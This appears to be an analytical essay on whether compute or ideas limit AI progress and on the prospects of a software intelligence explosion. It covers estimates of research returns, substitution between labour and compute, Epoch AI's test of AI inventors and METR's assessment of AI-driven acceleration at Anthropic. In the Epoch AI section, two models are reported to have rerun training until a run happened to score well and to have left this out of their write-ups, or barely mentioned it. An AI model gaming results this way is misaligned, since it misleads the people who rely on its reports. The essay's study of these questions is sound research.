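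The possible outcomes look roughly like this:

| | Ideas of 2008 | Ideas of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines of 2008** | AI as it was in 2008 | Small language models, after months on a supercomputer |
| **Machines of 2026** | Larger versions of old methods, then better methods as experiments became quick | AI as it is in 2026 |

The comparison can suggest which gift would have helped researchers sooner, and for a team that already had a supercomputer, it was probably the papers. But neither gift alone produces the AI of 2026, and the value of each depends on whether researchers already have the other, so the experiment cannot divide the credit between them.

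It also can't show what set the pace in reality, because neither the chips nor the ideas arrived all at once. Chips became cheaper year by year, and researchers adjusted their ideas to what they could afford to test. Modern papers report experiments run on later machines, so sending the papers back would also send back some of the benefit of later compute. Modern chips, likewise, embody years of ideas about chip design. Neither the papers nor the chips would come with the data, such as ImageNet, which did not appear until 2009.

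### Earlier barriers and the cost of a new paradigm

People who think compute sets the pace reply that general methods and more compute have repeatedly overcome supposed barriers. Critics doubted that larger models would reason, and later that agents would be useful without continual learning. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says progress is impossible without one particular missing ability. It is weaker evidence that no real barrier remains, because it leaves out abilities that scaling has not yet delivered. Several of the successes also combined more compute with a new training method.

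Compute-based forecasts also have a mixed record. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges that Cotra's 2020 forecast had impressively accurate premises but arrived at a date twenty years too late. Yudkowsky had warned that a forecaster could get the supply of compute right and still miss the date, because the amount needed was unknown. Since the predicted date was too late rather than too early, the error doesn't support people who expected scaling to stall.

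A second reply is that a new paradigm would itself need compute. Sutskever stressed how little compute the great ideas had used. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, and the experiments that introduced the transformer used at most 64, which he compared to about two GPUs of 2025. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people tested it with more and more compute, and asked how SSI would know which of 50 different ideas was the next transformer. OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments, while SSI had raised $3 billion in total.

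Sutskever replied that larger companies spread their compute across products and many projects, so the difference in how much each can devote to a new idea is smaller than it looks. He also thought that a really different approach could be shown to work without the largest scale. Barnett's finding that about half of the important pretraining innovations needed little compute partly supports him. But Patel's objection is strong for ideas that work well only in large models, and the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale. Researchers can find an idea with little compute, but they usually need much more to show that it is worth investing billions of dollars in.

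The leading companies could also turn to research in earnest if scaling stalled. They have little reason to bet everything on an unproven approach while the existing one keeps improving. Once it stopped, many of the world's best AI researchers would have both the motive and the computing power to look for another, which would probably shorten the wait for a new paradigm. It might not shorten it much, because some discoveries have to come one after another, as Sandberg argued in 2010, and thousands of people can miss the same idea.

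Even the optimists about a new paradigm leave time for scaling to continue. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, and Sutskever's shortest estimate is also five years. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would be more than 3,000 times larger in five years, though shortages of chips, electricity or money may prevent that. An idea that arrived then would either compete with much stronger language models or be combined with them, and a combination might bring gradual progress instead of the sudden leap Byrnes expects.

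### Lambert on cheap engineering

AI may be making ideas scarcer relative to the other inputs to research. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) argues that coding agents are removing the engineering work that used to slow research. For years, the best AI researchers were those who could make an idea work on complicated systems of thousands of chips. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at this engineering within a few years. A good idea could then be worth much more than skill in carrying it out, and he thinks Sutskever was early in announcing a new era of research.

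Lambert does not expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature". Agents can easily improve what they can measure, such as how fast a model trains or how much an answer costs. He predicts large efficiency gains there, and expects much of the near-term progress to come from using more inference compute with existing tools. He is much less confident that this will bring economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding.

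If engineering stops being the bottleneck, the next one could be either ideas or the compute needed to test them. Agents that write code quickly let each researcher propose more experiments, which all need the same chips. Lambert also thinks it reasonable that agents will automate much pretraining research within two or three years, at least on architecture and data selection for today's kind of model. Ideas of that sort would then be easy to produce too. The scarce ideas would be those for a different kind of model, which Byrnes, Sutskever and Sutton all say the field needs.

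## What the evidence implies once AI does the research

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about hardware and ideas because they wanted to know how fast AI would improve once AI did the research. Much of the record since then fits the view that compute sets the pace, but people did nearly all of that research, and their numbers grew slowly while compute grew fast. The record therefore doesn't establish that automated research will also advance only as fast as chips and budgets allow.

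Suppose, for illustration, that research output is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of compute, so the two matter equally. If compute grows fivefold a year and the number of researchers grows by 20 percent, compute accounts for about 90 percent of the growth in output. If AI then multiplied the research workforce by a hundred, output would rise tenfold with no increase in compute. Now suppose instead that output depends only on compute. The historical record would look almost the same, but a hundred times as many researchers would add nothing. Nobody has yet multiplied the number of researchers while holding compute fixed, so the past is a poor guide to which assumption is correct.

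### The feedback loop at fixed hardware

In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software ever faster without a matching growth in hardware. Many models of this loop depend on a single number, r, which measures how well research effort turns into better algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the common way to estimate it:

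r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research input)

If r is 1, doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency, so a given result takes half as much compute. If r is 2, the same doubling quadruples efficiency.

Once AI can do all of the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy ideas are found first, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Because the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

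| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for successive doublings | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |

When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, and progress accelerates. With r at 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency before the 21st month, so something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, must stop the process first. When r is below 1, progress slows, though it may start with a burst. In the last row, efficiency quadruples in a year and a half before the doublings become long.

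Estimates of r depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If research input has doubled every year (an invented figure), then a 1.6-fold yearly gain in efficiency, as in Gundlach's speed contest, gives an r of 0.7. The nearly threefold gain that Ho and colleagues found gives about 1.6, and Anson Ho's more recent guess of tenfold gives 3.3. Progress would fizzle out if r were 0.7 and explode at either of the higher values.

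### How growing compute inflates r

Some innovations, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. If training runs grow after someone invents one, the measured gain in efficiency grows too, and the estimate of r is too high for a world in which hardware stays fixed.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, illustrates this with made-up numbers for the mixture-of-experts design. In his example, the design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Researchers discover it when runs use 10^22 FLOP, scale up a thousandfold, and credit it with the full factor of 4. During a software intelligence explosion they couldn't have scaled up, so Davidson says the right figure would be 1.1. That figure exaggerates the problem a little. If the saving grows smoothly between his two points, it is already about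 1.8 at 10^22 FLOP. Measured in doublings, the factor of 4 is then about 2.3 times the true gain, compared with more than 14 times if the true figure were 1.1.

Davidson then asks how an AI company would measure its progress. Suppose it trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it calculates that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP and calculate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. Davidson supposes 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5.

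Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, this correction lowers it by about a quarter. An estimate of 2 would fall to about 1.5, still well above the threshold of 1, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Many published estimates are close to 1, so a modest bias can reverse the forecast.

Davidson thinks the real bias is smaller, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. Each comparison then covers only the latest methods, and compute has grown little since they were invented. In his example, compute triples each year, or grows 1.3-fold each quarter. If the improvements arrive evenly, measuring once a year makes a true r of 1 look like 1.3, and measuring every quarter makes it look like 1.08.

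This argument seems right for a company that measures progress that way, though Davidson is guessing that companies do. It is a weaker defense of public estimates of r, which often rely on the study by Ho and colleagues. Training compute grew at least a millionfold over the years the study covers, and its formula counts any benefit of scale-dependent methods as an effect of time. Davidson wants companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's compute, which would settle much of the question.

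### Ho on training compute as a bottleneck

Anson Ho reached a less comfortable conclusion in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, though he began with a correction in the other direction. Davidson and Daniel Eth had noted that existing estimates of r assume software improves threefold a year. Ho now considers that too slow, and he thought his own figure of tenfold would raise r several-fold. By the formula, r would only about double, and it would rise by less if research input has also been growing faster lately.

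But Ho also argued that these estimates count gains from larger training runs as the result of research effort. Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed came from scaling up two innovations, and Ho knew of no model of the explosion that treated training compute as a source of software progress. If hardware stopped growing, the gains from that source would stop too.

He suggests that automated researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding methods that greatly improve results at today's scale, or by combining many small savings that work at any scale. He suspects that both are hard, because otherwise people would already have found such methods. He admits that this is weak reassurance about what a data centre full of geniuses could find. Better training data might also get around the bottleneck, and an explosion in AI progress might come from building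 better reinforcement learning tasks alone.

Reasoning training somewhat supports the optimists about software, because it brought a large gain with little additional training compute. But an explosion on fixed hardware would need many such discoveries in a row. Ho leans against an explosion but doesn't think the bottlenecks rule it out. He thinks there is about a 15 percent chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in one year.

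Ho and Davidson agree that scale-dependence makes an explosion less likely. They disagree about how much of today's measured progress would remain if compute were held constant, and the measurement Davidson proposes would test both views.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a company suddenly has a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, they may spend most of their time waiting. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far labour can replace compute. They combined research compute K and research labour L into effective research effort F with a formula that economists often use:

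F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, each input is useless without the other, like left and right shoes. The table shows how research effort changes when compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
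|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 2-fold | 32-fold | 266-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Whitfill and Wu put this effort into an equation for the improvement of algorithms, in which A is algorithmic quality and θ a constant:

dA/dt = θA^φF^λ

The exponent φ describes whether ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Here r equals λ/(1 − φ). If σ is above 1, an explosion needs r above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort, and an explosion needs φ above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

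To estimate σ, they used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. The more a company responded by increasing its compute per employee, the more easily compute seems to substitute for employees. Their first estimate was σ = 2.58, well within the range that would allow an intelligence explosion.

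The second calculation counted experiments instead of raw compute. As models grow, an experiment close to the size of the best model takes more compute, so a company with ten times the compute may be able to run no more of these than before. This calculation gave σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

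The same data therefore support opposite forecasts, and even the first result depends on how it is calculated. Using only the years from 2020 reduced it to 1.49, and pricing compute differently gave 0.89. The paper calls the 0.89 estimate qualitatively similar to the main result, but an estimate below 1 implies that compute caps progress.

The data on research compute are the weakest, which makes it hard to give much weight to the result of either calculation. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An error in that ratio would do no harm if it were the same for every company and year, but nobody knows whether it was. The assumption is especially damaging to the second calculation, because it fixes in advance how many large experiments a company could run. That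 calculation also uses training compute to explain research compute, which was itself calculated as a third of training compute. This helps explain why it accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

The disagreement behind the two calculations is about what a clever researcher can learn from a small experiment. Whitfill and Wu, who cite an earlier post by Davidson summarising the dispute, grant that more labour could help researchers choose and design experiments better and make more use of small tests to plan large ones. If researchers can reliably predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed level of this skill doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, since human researchers already have it to some degree. But if AI researchers keep getting better at it, they can run more and more useful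 experiments without new hardware. Some past ideas worked only in small models, which suggests that this is difficult, though the people who misjudged them had limited time.

Even unlimited compute for experiments would leave other constraints. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that millions of virtual researchers might still be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results. Tadepalli's October 2026 model of automated research deliberately omits bottlenecks in compute for experiments and training, so an explosion in that model does not show that those bottlenecks are weak.

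### Epoch AI's test of machine inventors

All these models assume AI that can do a researcher's whole job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye reported a direct test of this for Epoch AI. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and told them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

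On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. The method made training slower, and after adjusting for this, Owen and Bye credited it with 15 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its write-up. A company that relied on models like these for research would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

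Newer models did better, but they had an unfair advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so the models still had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one. The AI company Prime Intellect found something similar when it let models do research on their own without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

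One invention is a small sample, and Owen and Bye say models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. Still, the test is good evidence that the loop in the standard model had not closed by the autumn of 2026. If AI does 90 percent of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project goes only ten times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI can greatly speed up research without being able to invent things alone. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

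METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

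Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in how much researchers get done. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Suppose that better methods normally supply 60 percent of the growth in effective compute and larger training runs supply 40 percent. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, methods must improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Cotra's range is two to three times. If experiment compute and labour matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, which raises her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

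More direct measurements give smaller numbers, though they measure different things. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster using a randomly assigned AI model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to the older model, not to working without AI. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

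If AI labour doubled progress while experiment compute grew at its old rate, the second estimate by Whitfill and Wu must be wrong, because with σ near zero, extra labour would have added almost nothing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether experiment compute did grow at its old rate. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. In a model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Progress then doubles if labour alone rises about 3.5-fold, or if labour and compute both double. After counting the additional compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. His explanation is plausible because Anthropic's spending has grown enormously.

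The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more radical doubt in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after the assessment came out. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning training was introduced and coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The acceleration at Anthropic may therefore be the same one-time gain from reasoning training, a year later. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of the pace now. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't evaluate them.

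METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion too. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Anthropic's compute was growing the whole time. The assessment is therefore decent evidence that AI labour can speed up research while compute is growing, but it doesn't show what would happen if compute stayed fixed.

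### Results that would favour a sudden or a gradual rise

Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the debate needed experiments more than further analysis of old data. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials to measure σ. An AI company could give some research teams much less compute than others and see how far more AI assistance makes up for it. These results would be the most informative:

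| Measurement | Favours a sudden rise | Favours a gradual rise |
|---|---|---|
| New methods trained with last year's compute | They keep most of their advantage | Most of the advantage disappears |
| Research teams with less experiment compute but more AI help | They keep up with the other teams | They fall behind, however many AI researchers they have |
| Predictions of large training runs from small ones | AI researchers get steadily better at them | Promising ideas keep failing at full scale |
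| Tests like Epoch AI's, with inventions the models have not seen | Models match the human invention and report their results honestly | Models still need people to supply ideas and check the work |
| Pace of improvement at companies whose research compute has stopped growing | Each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last | Each doubling takes longer, perhaps after an early burst |
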